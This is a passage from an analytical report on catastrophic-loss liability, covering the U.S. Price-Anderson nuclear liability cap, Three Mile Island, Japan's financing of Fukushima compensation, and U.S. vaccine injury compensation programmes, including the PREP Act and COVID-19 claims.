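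Reactor owners have a reason to watch each other, since all of them pay for one company's accident. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), which proposes the nuclear model for AI developers, explains that the mutual company insuring the utilities' own property requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants. The institute once got a utility's chief executive removed by showing his board and the NRC the warnings he had ignored.

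The government still indemnifies the owners of smaller reactors. For a reactor below 100 megawatts, the owner needs insurance of at most $74 million, and the government covers damage above that, up to the old limit of $560 million. This rule mattered little when all commercial reactors were large, but several companies now plan to sell small ones. The Department of Energy also indemnifies the contractors that run its nuclear facilities, for up to $16.6 billion per accident. These contractors pay none of the public's claims, so the law relies on civil fines for safety violations and criminal penalties for deliberate ones.

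### What Congress has promised above the cap

If damage exceeds the cap, Congress has promised to "take whatever action is determined to be necessary" to compensate the public fully and promptly. The U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, which contains the Act's current text, sets out the procedure. Once a court finds that claims may exceed the cap, the President has 90 days to send Congress an estimate of the excess, possible sources of money and at least one compensation plan. The Act expressly leaves Congress free to tax reactor owners to raise the money.

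The undertaking gives victims no claim they could enforce in court. A later Congress could vote for partial compensation or none, and the victims could not recover the rest from the company. The U.S. Code does prevent the first claimants from taking everything, as some feared would happen with the airlines' insurance. When claims may exceed the cap, payments beyond 15% of it, about $2.4 billion, require a court's approval. The plan for distributing the rest must set money aside for people whose illness may appear years later.

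American victims of a nuclear accident would need these protections more than property owners did after September 11. Ordinary home and business insurance in the United States excludes nuclear accidents, so a family that lost its house to contamination would depend almost entirely on Price-Anderson money.

### What victims have to prove

Under the Price-Anderson Act, the NRC and the insurers can make emergency payments to victims without requiring them to give up their claims. They later subtract these payments from any settlement or judgment.

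The Act also makes it easier to find a defendant who can pay, through an arrangement called economic channelling. In the United States, victims may sue the manufacturer of a defective part, but the reactor owner's insurance and the industry's premiums cover whatever the manufacturer owes. Japan uses legal channelling for nuclear accidents, which bars suits against the manufacturer, as in the earlier example of the chemical plant with a defective pump. The manufacturer avoids the cost under both systems, but an American court can still issue a judgment naming the company whose part failed.

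*Public Law 89-645* (1966) introduced a rule that the reactor owner gives up most of its defences in the worst accidents, which the law calls "extraordinary nuclear occurrences". These are releases that cause substantial radiation and damage outside the plant. The owner cannot argue that it took every reasonable precaution, that the victim was careless, or, if the victim sued within three years of discovering the injury and its cause, that the claim is too old. This is close to strict liability, but victims must still prove that the release caused their loss, which is as difficult for cancer as in the earlier example of the factory's emissions.

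The NRC decides whether an accident qualifies, using criteria in federal regulations (eCFR). If it decides that the accident does not qualify, the owner keeps its legal defences.

The rule on punitive damages is less clear. In 1984, the Supreme Court allowed a jury to award them against Kerr-McGee, whose plutonium had contaminated an employee, Karen Silkwood. Four years later, Congress prohibited punitive damages against anyone for whom the government must make payments under an indemnity agreement. By then, the federal indemnity for large reactors had effectively ended. In 2021, the NRC's chairman, Christopher Hanson, approved a draft report recommending that Congress clarify whether the ban protects the owners of these reactors at all. According to the draft, attached to Hanson's *Policy Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet* (2021), the ban might apply to every company with an indemnity agreement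 or only where the damage exceeded private cover.

### The Supreme Court and the cap

People who lived near two nuclear plants under construction in North and South Carolina challenged the cap in the 1970s, together with an environmental group and a labour union. A federal trial judge agreed that the cap violated the Constitution, partly because it could leave victims uncompensated and encourage irresponsibility. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978).

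The residents had to show that the law they challenged was harming them, and did so by proving that the plants would probably not exist without it. But this also helped Duke Power's case, because it showed that Congress had a rational reason for the cap. The Court held that the Act gave victims a reasonable substitute for their ordinary right to sue: an assured fund, a defendant that could not use its main defences, and a promise from Congress to act if the money ran out. The justices accepted that any figure for the cap would be arbitrary, and they considered an accident above $560 million very unlikely.

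They also rejected the argument about irresponsibility, reasoning that a serious accident would put a utility's own plant, and perhaps its survival, at risk regardless of what it owed the neighbours. The first major accident, nine months later, supported this reasoning.

### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water, and part of its core melted. Little radioactive material escaped. When the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area, insurance adjusters were ready to pay their living expenses. Some families later returned the money they had not spent. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

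The insurers settled a class action for economic losses, but about 2,000 people sued over illnesses they attributed to radiation. The NRC had ruled that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the owner could still use its legal defences. The claims failed on causation because the courts found too little evidence that the plaintiffs had received harmful doses. The litigation ended in 2003, twenty-four years after the accident.

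Insurers paid about $71 million, of which $42 million went to claimants and $29 million to legal and other expenses. Site insurance covered the full amount and was not exhausted. Some NRC documents put the available coverage at $140 million and others at $160 million. No reactor owner has ever had to pay a retrospective premium.

The clean-up at Three Mile Island cost $973 million, almost fourteen times as much as the liability claims. Price-Anderson covers only harm to the public, so the owner was responsible for the clean-up, but it could not pay for it alone. The NRC has since required owners to insure each site for at least $1.06 billion of clean-up costs. The cost of the clean-up gave utilities a strong financial reason to avoid a similar accident, even though the public's claims had cost the owner very little. A liability cap may still be harmful for worse accidents, where the damage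 outside the plant could be far greater than the damage inside.

### How large is the subsidy?

Critics of Price-Anderson call the cap a subsidy, because reactor owners do not have to insure against damage above it. In principle, the subsidy is easy to define. If an accident that causes harm h has a probability p per reactor per year, and C is the industry's cap, the subsidy for each reactor is

S = p × (h − C)

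per year, added up over every size of accident for which h exceeds C. The difficulty is that nobody has good data on p or h for accidents this rare.

Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell made the first well-known estimate of the subsidy in 1990. They used the premiums that insurers charged for the first layer of cover to infer how likely larger losses were. They estimated the subsidy at about $60 million per reactor per year before 1982 and $22 million after Congress raised the cap in 1988. In 1998, Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes used the same approach but corrected an error in the calculation, which reduced the post-1988 figure to about $2.3 million. In *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), the Congressional Budget Office put the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1% of what electricity from a new plant would cost.

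To compare the estimates, suppose that every accident above the cap causes $100 billion in damage, about $83.7 billion more than today's cap. Dividing each estimate by this excess gives the implied probability of such an accident.

| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor per year | Average time between $100 billion accidents, with 95 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell, after 1988 | $22 million | 40 years |
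| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $2.3 million | 380 years |
| Congressional Budget Office | $0.6 million | 1,500 years |

These conversions ignore inflation. Adjusting for it would raise the accident frequency implied by the older estimates. The conversions also depend heavily on the assumed damage. If a typical large accident caused $30 billion in damage, it would have to happen about six times as often to produce the same subsidy.

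The NRC's safety analysis allows a rough check of these subsidy estimates. The draft that Hanson approved puts the probability of an accident that damages a reactor core at 5% over ten years, apparently for all American reactors together, or one such accident every 200 years. Most of these accidents might do little damage outside the plant, as at Three Mile Island. If one in ten caused $100 billion of damage outside, the subsidy would be about $440,000 per reactor per year, close to the Congressional Budget Office's figure. If half did, it would be $2.2 million, close to the corrected estimate of 1998. Only Dubin and Rothwell's original figure is hard to reconcile with the analysis, because it would require large disasters to happen several times as often as core damage.

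Premiums are a weak basis for such estimates. Insurers charge for expenses and uncertainty as well as expected claims, and their price for covering the first few hundred million dollars of damage contains little information about the chance of $100 billion in damage. Probabilities from engineering models have a different weakness, because the models can omit anything the engineers failed to imagine.

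Abolishing the cap would also cost the owner less than S, because an owner without a cap would still pay no more than its assets and insurance. The rest of S is a risk that the public would bear under ordinary tort law too. Price-Anderson improves on ordinary law for many victims, because it makes the owners of 94 other reactors contribute to damage that one company could never pay for. But the cap removes any reason for owners to buy insurance beyond it, and the average subsidy does not measure how victims would fare after an actual disaster.

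### Fukushima and unlimited liability

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The cores of three reactors melted, and more than 150,000 people left their homes.

Japan's 1961 law makes the operator of a nuclear plant liable even if it was not careless, and makes no one else liable. For that reason, residents who sued General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, which had built the reactors, lost. The law exempts the operator only in cases of war, insurrection or an exceptionally grave natural disaster. Some business leaders argued that a magnitude 9 earthquake must qualify, but the government refused to apply the exemption.

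TEPCO was therefore liable for all the damage, but its cover amounted to only about 1% of what it has since paid. The law required ¥120 billion of insurance or other security per plant. Private insurers excluded earthquakes, so the government provided the money under an indemnity agreement for which TEPCO had paid fees.

By 2025, TEPCO's running total of payments had passed ¥11 trillion, or about $75 billion at that year's exchange rates, including money for decontamination. The government's 2023 estimate of the accident's full cost was ¥23.4 trillion:

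- ¥9.2 trillion for compensation
- ¥4 trillion for decontamination
- ¥2.2 trillion for storing contaminated soil
- ¥8 trillion for dismantling the reactors

The full cost of the Fukushima accident is roughly $290 billion at the 2011 exchange rate of about 80 yen to the dollar, and $156 billion at the 2024 rate of about 150. The change in exchange rate may partly explain why the Congressional Research Service cites media reports of more than $90 billion in damage to the public, while the NRC's 2021 draft gives damages above $200 billion in 2011 dollars. Both figures are far above the American cap for one accident. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the combined limit for three reactors failing at one American site would be $47.8 billion, treating each failure as a separate accident.

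### How the state financed TEPCO's payments

TEPCO could not have paid these sums itself. In September 2011, the government set up a public body, now called the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation, to fund the company. The government gives this body special bonds, which it cashes as claims come in. It passes the money to TEPCO, which pays the victims. TEPCO records the aid as income but does not record the future repayments as a debt, which has kept the company solvent on paper.

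Every company with a nuclear plant helps repay the compensation through an annual contribution. For several years these contributions totalled ¥163 billion a year, about 35% of it from TEPCO, which also owes an additional contribution that depends on its profits. The arrangement resembles the American retrospective premiums, but Japan imposed it after the accident, so the other utilities could not have objected to TEPCO's safety record knowing that they would share the cost.

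The utilities may include their ordinary contributions in regulated prices, so their customers also pay. TEPCO cannot pass on its additional contribution in this way. The government also decided to recover ¥2.4 trillion of the compensation cost through charges for using the electricity grid over forty years from 2020.

The government is supposed to cover the ¥4 trillion cost of decontamination from the profit on selling its shares in TEPCO. The public body bought ¥1 trillion of new shares in 2012, which gave it a majority of the votes, and would have to sell them for ¥5 trillion to make that profit. The state pays for storing the contaminated soil from its energy budget. It also bears the interest on the money it advances. Japan's Board of Audit estimated in 2018 that this interest could reach about ¥218 billion, with repayment lasting until around 2051.

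### Claims and lawsuits in Japan

A committee of experts published guidelines on what TEPCO should pay, including ¥100,000 a month for each evacuee's distress. Victims could apply directly to TEPCO, ask a public claims centre to mediate, or sue, and they could switch between these routes. In its first settlement forms, TEPCO asked claimants to promise not to make further claims, but it removed this clause after public criticism.

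The Nuclear Damage Compensation Dispute Resolution Center charged no fee and resolved most of its cases by agreement, but it could not impose a settlement. About 15,000 residents of the town of Namie applied together, and in 2014 the centre proposed that TEPCO pay each of them an extra ¥50,000 a month. TEPCO repeatedly refused, although it had promised to respect the centre's proposals, and the mediation ended in 2018 without a settlement.

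Victims could also sue for more compensation. In March 2022, Japan's Supreme Court let stand judgments that required TEPCO to pay about ¥1.4 billion to some 3,700 people, beyond what the guidelines provided. The expert committee revised its guidelines that December, and TEPCO began to pay more to many people who had never sued. If victims had waived their claims in 2011 in return for the first payments, TEPCO would have had no legal reason to pay them more.

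The same plaintiffs also sued the state, arguing that it should have ordered TEPCO to prepare for a large tsunami. A government panel had warned of the danger in 2002. The Supreme Court ruled for the state in June 2022, by three votes to one. It concluded that a sea wall based on the panel's warning would probably not have stopped the actual tsunami, which was larger and came from a different direction. The dissenting judge thought that the regulator could have required other measures, such as watertight buildings. The state has therefore financed most of the compensation without being legally responsible for any of the harm.

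TEPCO shareholders sued the company's former directors. In July 2022, the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company ¥13.3 trillion, finding that they had put off protective measures despite a 2008 internal estimate that a tsunami could exceed 15 metres. The Tokyo High Court reversed this judgment in June 2025, ruling that the warnings were not reliable enough to require the directors to act. The shareholders appealed to the Supreme Court. Even a final victory would bring in only a tiny fraction of the sum, because the directors could not pay trillions of yen, and the money would go to TEPCO rather than directly to victims.

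### Did public money protect TEPCO?

The Japanese state rescued TEPCO without requiring victims to give up their claims. In the expression for a firm's expected payment, a stayed near zero and there was no C. The state added to W, the money available to pay claims, so that TEPCO could meet liabilities that would otherwise have bankrupted it.

The main alternative was a court-supervised bankruptcy, which Japan had used for its largest airline a year earlier. It would probably have wiped out the shareholders and forced the banks to accept losses. The government argued that it would also have hurt the victims. Japanese law gave the holders of TEPCO's bonds, worth about ¥5 trillion, priority over other creditors, including people with claims for damages. The rescue protected the lenders as well as the victims, but as its critics pointed out, the government could have paid the victims directly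 and let TEPCO fail.

TEPCO's bondholders were paid in full. Its shareholders lost much more, as the share price fell by about 90%, dividends stopped and the new shares diluted their stake, but they kept some value that a bankruptcy would probably have wiped out. TEPCO lost its independence and will be making repayments for decades. Because the state charges no interest, those repayments are worth less than their face value. At an interest rate of 2%, ¥100 repaid in equal instalments over thirty years is worth about ¥75 today.

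The rescue therefore protected TEPCO's lenders almost completely and its owners only in part. Lenders that expect a rescue have less reason to check a utility's safety precautions, such as the height of its sea wall. Before 2011, however, investors had no legal guarantee of a rescue. The law provided only that the government would give an operator the necessary help, without specifying what that help would be.

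TEPCO faced unlimited liability but did not act on its own tsunami estimate. One accident is not enough to show whether unlimited liability makes operators more careful in general, but TEPCO's finances suggest one reason the threat was weak. Its net assets before the accident were about ¥2.5 trillion, so a bill of ¥3 trillion would have ruined it, just as one of ¥15 trillion would.

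## Vaccines and pandemic medicines in the United States

A vaccine may injure a few of the millions of people who take it, often without any mistake by the company that made it. Congress has limited the liability of American vaccine makers three times since 1976, each time because it feared they would stop supplying the country. In 1976, it made the federal government the only defendant for injuries from the swine flu vaccine. In 1986, it created a no-fault compensation programme for routine vaccines, funded by a tax on each dose. In 2005, it gave the makers of emergency vaccines and drugs immunity from almost every lawsuit and set up a separate fund for the injured, which has rejected nearly all the COVID-19 claims it has decided.

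### The swine flu programme of 1976

*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) cites a memo of January 5, 1976, in which an official at the federal Center for Disease Control warned that liability might drive vaccine makers out of business. Within weeks, soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a flu that seemed related to the deadly strain of 1918, and President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate almost everyone in the country. Insurers then refused to insure the manufacturers against claims over the new vaccine, and the manufacturers would not supply it without insurance.

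Congress broke the deadlock in August with a law that allowed anyone injured by the vaccine to sue only the United States, not the manufacturer or the clinic that gave the injection. Claimants could use any legal theory available against the manufacturer under state law, including strict liability, but a judge would decide the case without a jury and could not award punitive damages. The government could recover its costs from a manufacturer or other participant only if that party had been negligent or had broken its contract.

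The epidemic never came. In December 1976, after about 45 million people had received the vaccine, the government suspended the programme because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often causes paralysis and occasionally death.

Claims came in much faster than the government could handle them. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Updated Audit of Selected Aspects of the Swine Flu Program* that claimants had filed more than 3,000 claims by December 1978, for a total of about $3.2 billion. The government had paid 11 of them, for a total of $36,600. GAO's *Processing of Claims Resulting From the Swine Flu Program* (1981) counted almost 4,000 claims and 1,000 lawsuits. The Justice Department took an average of 403 days just to recommend what to do with a claim, partly because claimants were slow to send information and partly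 because there were too few staff for medical reviews.

The government agreed that people with Guillain-Barré syndrome did not have to show that anyone had been negligent, only that the vaccine had caused their illness. Even that could be difficult. One man fell ill 16 weeks after his injection, and his case depended on whether the vaccine could have been responsible after so long. The government eventually paid about $90 million in all.

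The manufacturers had $230 million of liability insurance, which the government helped pay for because it treated the insurance as a production cost. GAO thought the government might recover some of its liability costs from the manufacturers, but there is no sign that it recovered any significant sum. Negligence would have been hard to prove because the side effect was unexpected.

In 1977, GAO advised Congress to settle on a national liability policy before the next mass vaccination. It suggested two cheaper arrangements. The government could assume all the liability if it kept testing every batch of vaccine itself, or insurers could adjust the manufacturers' premiums afterwards to match the claims. Congress did not pass a lasting law until the supply of a childhood vaccine was in danger.

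### A tax, a table and a choice

In the early 1980s, television programmes blamed the DTP vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), for brain damage in children. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), families filed nine lawsuits against DTP makers between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew. The third, Lederle Laboratories, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, and its production problems in 1984 led to shortages. Later research suggests that many of the children had a genetic form of epilepsy that the vaccine did not cause.

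Parents, for their part, complained that even strong claims cost too much and took too long. Congress tried to solve both problems with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. The programme began taking claims in 1988.

An injured person files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services in the Court of Federal Claims, a federal court in Washington. A special master, who works much like a judge, decides the case. People must go through this process before they can sue a manufacturer, or whoever gave the injection, for more than $1,000 (Congressional Research Service, *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters*, 2026).

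The government publishes a Vaccine Injury Table, which lists vaccines, the injuries associated with each, and the period within which the first symptoms must appear. If a claimant's injury and its timing match the Table, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused the injury unless the government proves another cause. The Table covers Guillain-Barré syndrome that begins between 3 and 42 days after a seasonal flu vaccine. Someone who first fell ill after 16 weeks, like the man in the swine flu case, would not get this presumption.

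People with other injuries, or with symptoms outside the listed period, can still claim, but they must prove causation by the ordinary standard of more likely than not. They need a medical theory that connects the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and a plausible interval between vaccination and injury. No claimant has to prove that the manufacturer was careless or the vaccine defective.

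**The award.** Successful claimants receive their medical and care costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The award for a death is also $250,000. Congress has never raised these amounts, which would be roughly $700,000 today if they had kept up with inflation since 1988. The total award for an injury has no limit, so a child who needs lifelong care can receive far more than the family of a child who dies. The programme also pays claimants' lawyers, usually even when the claim fails, and the lawyers may not charge their clients anything extra.

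A vaccine claimant can accept the judgment and give up the right to sue, or reject it and go to court. Unlike applicants to the September 11th fund, vaccine claimants know their exact award before they decide. They can also withdraw and sue if the special master has not ruled within 240 days.

Congress meant most cases to take no more than 240 days, but a decision now takes two to three years on average. More than 3,400 petitions were pending in September 2025, and the law allows only eight special masters.

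The programme's money comes from an excise tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a dose against measles, mumps and rubella carries a tax of $2.25, according to HRSA (2025), the federal health agency that administers the programme. Manufacturers can add the tax to their prices.

The tax is a form of recoupment, but it gives a company no reason to make its vaccine safer, because the rate does not depend on how many injuries the vaccine causes. Flu vaccine and the vaccine against Hib, a bacterial infection, carry the same tax per dose. Yet among petitions filed from 2006 to 2024, the programme compensated about three for every million doses of flu vaccine and one for every ten million doses of Hib vaccine. Many of the flu claims concern shoulder injuries from a badly placed needle, so the difference is weak evidence of how safe the vaccines themselves are.

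### What the vaccine programme has paid

By August 1, 2026, people had filed 30,096 petitions with the programme, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). Of the 26,670 that special masters and judges had decided, 13,310 led to compensation and 13,360 were dismissed. The programme had paid about $5.0 billion to claimants and $650 million for their lawyers' fees and costs.

The overall split is even, but the share of petitions that succeed has risen sharply. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), a review by a health policy research organisation, reports that 28% succeeded in the fiscal years 2006 to 2015 and 77% in the following decade. The earlier figure includes thousands of petitions that blamed vaccines for autism. Special masters examined that theory in test cases, found no credible evidence for it, and then dismissed the remaining petitions, most of them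 in 2011 and 2012.

The average award has also fallen, from about $926,000 in 2000 to $138,000 in 2025. The programme began to cover flu vaccines in 2005 and added shoulder injuries to the Table in 2017. Congress designed the programme for children, but *Report from the Department of Justice* (Pearlman, 2025) found that adults accounted for 94% of petitions over a recent period of about 17 months.

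A payment does not necessarily mean that a vaccine caused the injury. About 60% of compensated petitions end in a settlement in which the government does not concede that the vaccine was the cause. Settlements are part of the reason so many claimants succeed, since they let both sides avoid a long argument over the science.

Legal costs per dollar of compensation are much lower in the programme than in ordinary litigation. Over its lifetime, the programme has paid 13 cents in claimants' legal costs for each dollar of compensation, although this rose to 45 cents in 2025 as awards shrank. Neither figure includes the cost of the government's own lawyers, medical reviewers or special masters. Shavell estimates that the court system costs a dollar or more for each dollar received. That estimate includes such administrative costs, so the true gap is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest.

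The trust fund that holds the tax revenue currently has enough money. It had $4.66 billion in September 2025 and received more that year from interest ($169 million) than from the tax ($131 million).

### How the Supreme Court ended suits over design

Hannah Bruesewitz was about six months old when she received a dose of Lederle's DTP vaccine in April 1992. Within 24 hours she began to have seizures, with more than 100 over the next month. Doctors diagnosed a seizure disorder and developmental delay. A special master denied her parents' petition but awarded $126,800 for their legal costs. Her parents rejected the judgment and in 2005 sued Wyeth, which had bought Lederle, arguing that the vaccine had a defective design.

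American law recognises three kinds of product defect: manufacturing defects, such as a contaminated batch; inadequate warnings; and design defects, which affect every unit even if the factory made no mistakes. The 1986 Act frees manufacturers from liability for side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and accompanied by proper directions and warnings. The Bruesewitz family argued that a side effect is avoidable, and the manufacturer therefore liable, if the company could have used a safer design.

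The Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs in February 2011, by six votes to two. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that a company could avoid any side effect by making a different vaccine without the harmful ingredient, so the word "unavoidable" would mean nothing if changing the design counted as a way to avoid side effects. Congress had also mentioned manufacture and warnings but not design, and he took the omission to be deliberate. He concluded that the side effects of a properly made vaccine with proper warnings were unavoidable by definition.

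Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, thought Congress meant to leave some vaccine designs open to challenge. In her view, a side effect was unavoidable only if no feasible alternative design would have eliminated it without compromising the vaccine's cost and usefulness. Scalia replied that nobody could say how much more an alternative could cost, or how much less effective it could be, before it failed this test. He added that judges could not use the test to dismiss weak cases early, so it would give manufacturers little protection.

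The ruling made the right to reject an award much less valuable. Claimants can still sue over a bad batch or inadequate warnings. But a manufacturer that followed federal rules has a strong defence against claims about warnings, and it owes no punitive damages unless it committed fraud, deliberately withheld information or otherwise broke the law. Someone injured by a vaccine that was properly made and labelled has no realistic claim in court, even if a better design existed. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* predicted that the decision would also end thousands of potential suits over autism.

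The Justice Department told the Court that 99.8% of successful claimants had accepted their awards, and the waiver already protected manufacturers from suits by those people. The immunity matters most for people like the Bruesewitzes, who received no award from the programme.

### Supply and safer designs

The case for protecting manufacturers rests largely on the 1980s, when two of the three suppliers of an essential vaccine left the market. No company could have paid damages worth 200 times its sales. Scalia argued that taxing vaccines to fund the compensation programme, while leaving liability for design defects almost unchanged, would have given manufacturers little reason to return.

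There is also an economic reason to treat vaccines differently from most products. A vaccinated child is less likely to infect others, but the manufacturer cannot charge them for that benefit. If it must still pay for every injury, it may stop making a vaccine that does far more good than harm.

The main objection to the decision is that manufacturers lost a reason to improve their designs. Sotomayor warned that it left a ["regulatory vacuum"]. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses vaccines that are safe and effective, but does not require the best design available. Many vaccines also have only one or two suppliers, so a company may not lose sales to a safer rival. Under ordinary law, the threat of a lawsuit would give companies another reason to improve their designs.

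The majority answered that Congress had replaced both functions of such lawsuits, with the compensation programme paying the injured and federal agencies promoting better vaccines. The government monitors licensed vaccines for side effects, funds research and can withdraw a licence. Scalia pointed out that the Act and the FDA's rules deal in detail with manufacture and warnings but never mention design defects, which suggested to him that Congress had left design to the experts.

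The history of DTP offers some support to both sides. Japan switched in 1981 to a newer kind of pertussis vaccine that causes fewer fevers and other reactions. American regulators approved one for older children in 1991 and for infants in 1996, and Wyeth stopped making the old vaccine in 1998. So the safer design did reach American children after Congress had limited liability, but up to fifteen years after Japan adopted it. Families have filed 3,986 petitions over the old vaccine and 619 over its basic successor, DTaP, although changes in the Table and in publicity explain part of that drop. The new vaccine's protection against whooping cough also fades sooner, so a jury comparing the two designs would have had to weigh the kind of trade-off that worried Scalia.

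The collapse in supply is a good argument for limiting liability, but a weaker one for barring every suit over a vaccine's design. For over twenty years after the Act, the Supreme Court did not settle whether such suits were allowed, yet manufacturers did not leave the market as they had in the early 1980s. But most courts that considered the question sided with the manufacturers, so this period was not a real test of open liability.

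Congress could also have followed the example of its 1976 swine flu programme by having the government pay the injured and keep the right to recover its costs from a manufacturer that negligently ignored a safer design. Claimants would not have had to sue, and manufacturers would have kept a financial reason to improve. Manufacturers would also have faced a single plaintiff with access to scientific advice, instead of hundreds of juries. However, the government seldom uses such a right, as the swine flu programme and the September 11th fund both showed.

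### Immunity in an emergency

After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, Congress worried that companies would refuse to make medicines for a biological attack or a pandemic. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005, or PREP Act, lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services declare that certain "countermeasures", such as vaccines, drugs and tests, qualify for legal protection. This protects the companies that make and distribute them and the people who administer them. Declarations currently cover ten threats, including anthrax, Ebola and COVID-19.

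The immunity covers claims of negligence and strict liability, whether they concern design, manufacturing defects or inadequate warnings. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which is much harder to prove than negligence. The defendant must have intended to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious risk so great that harm would very probably outweigh any benefit. Claimants must apply to the compensation programme before they sue, and must sue in a federal court in Washington.

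The exception is even narrower for products that the FDA regulates. *The Two-Part Government Shield* points out that an injured person can bring the claim only after the government has taken enforcement action against the manufacturer. In the essay, chellee, a patient who is campaigning for people who report vaccine injuries, calls the exception virtually impossible to use. It would indeed be unavailable when victims most need it, which is when a regulator has missed the misconduct.

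People injured by a countermeasure can apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which HRSA also runs. They must apply within one year of receiving the product, even if symptoms appear later. The older vaccine programme usually allows three years from the first symptom. Applicants must show with "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" that the product directly caused a serious physical injury, unless the government has published a table that covers the injury, which it has not done for COVID-19 products.

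HRSA staff decide claims without a hearing. An unsuccessful applicant can ask the agency to reconsider but cannot appeal to a court. The programme covers medical costs and lost income that nobody else has paid, but not lawyers' fees or pain and suffering. It also provides a death benefit, which was $370,376 in one case, according to the blog post *Another C19 vax death compensated by CICP* by thevaccinecourt (2026).

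Congress funds this programme from general taxation, so manufacturers contribute nothing. In the expression for a firm's expected payment, a is close to 1 and R is zero. The immunity also takes effect before most people receive the product. A company that expects a PREP Act declaration therefore knows, while still testing a vaccine, that victims will almost certainly be unable to sue.

A manufacturer that is shielded from lawsuits can still lose sales. Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine caused rare but dangerous blood clots. Patients could not sue the company for negligence, but the FDA restricted the vaccine in 2022, and it left the American market the next year. This kind of penalty requires that regulators find the problem and that buyers have an alternative. Both conditions held in 2022, but they might not hold early in an epidemic, when only one vaccine exists.

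### Why so few COVID-19 claims succeed

The countermeasures programme received 491 claims in its first decade and 13,333 COVID-19 claims by mid-2024, according to GAO's *COVID-19*. By June 1, 2026, COVID-19 claims had reached 14,152. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) shows that the agency had decided 7,407 of them and found 109 eligible. It had paid 60, was still calculating benefits for 45, and had found no reimbursable expenses in the other four.

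| | Vaccine programme | Countermeasures programme, COVID-19 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims filed | 30,096 | 14,152 |
| Claims decided | 26,670 | 7,407 |
| Found eligible | 13,310 (50%) | 109 (1.5%) |
| Who decides | Special masters, with appeal to the courts | HRSA staff, with no appeal to the courts |
| Lawyers' fees | Usually paid | Not paid |
| Source of money | Tax on each dose | General taxation |
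| Right to sue the manufacturer | After rejecting the judgment, but not over design | Only for wilful misconduct |

Most rejected COVID-19 claims failed before anyone weighed the evidence on causation. HRSA denied 2,944 because the applicant had not supplied the necessary medical records, 2,633 because the applicant had missed the one-year deadline, and 264 because the claim did not concern a covered product. It rejected another 1,457 because the proof was insufficient or the applicant had not suffered a covered injury.

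Counting only these 1,457 claims and the 109 successful ones raises the success rate from 1.5% to 7%. That is still far below the vaccine programme's rate, even though the programme's rate includes petitions that failed for missing a deadline. Settlements do not explain the whole difference either. The government conceded or a court awarded compensation in 30% of the decided vaccine petitions filed from 2006 to 2024, not counting settlements.

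Some of the remaining gap may reflect weaker claims, since COVID-19 vaccines attracted exceptional publicity and many people fell ill by coincidence in the months after an injection. But the difference in rules would produce a gap even between equally strong claims. Claimants in the vaccine program often benefit from the Table's presumption, pay nothing for a lawyer, and need to prove causation only on the balance of probabilities.

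The countermeasures programme's payments also tend to be small. KFF reviewed 81 payments for all products, made over about sixteen years and totalling just over $13 million. Sixty were below $10,000, while one payment of $5.9 million, for a clotting disorder linked to a COVID-19 vaccine, made up almost half the total. One person who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome after the 2009 swine flu vaccine received $30.93, according to HRSA (2025). The programme pays only what other sources have not covered, so even someone with a serious injury may receive a small payment.

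### Proposals to change the two programmes

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines who became Secretary of Health and Human Services in 2025, has called the vaccine programme a "morass of inefficiency, favoritism, and outright corruption". KFF notes that he gave no evidence. He wants the programme to cover more injuries, including autism, and some of his allies have proposed as many as 300 additions to the Table.

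Kennedy can change the Table by regulation, but he must first give an expert commission at least 90 days to review the proposal and the public 180 days to comment. Opponents could then challenge the change in court. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service still described the addition of autism as speculative.

Such a change would not make manufacturers liable, but it could bankrupt the trust fund. Its $4.66 billion would cover only 4,660 awards of $1 million each, and autism affects far more children than that. If the money ran out, Congress would have to raise the tax, use general revenue or let claimants go unpaid.

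Congress has not passed either of two bills that would change the rules for vaccine injury claims. Representative Paul Gosar introduced one in 2024 to let people sue vaccine manufacturers directly again and to remove COVID-19 vaccines from the PREP Act. Kennedy endorsed it before he took office. *Kennedy Can End Big Pharma's COVID Immunity With a Signature*, a Malone News article by opponents of the liability shield, criticised him in September 2026 for not having ended the shield since. The earlier bill, the Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act, would have kept the shield but added special masters, raised the limits on awards in line with inflation and moved COVID-19 vaccines into the older programme.

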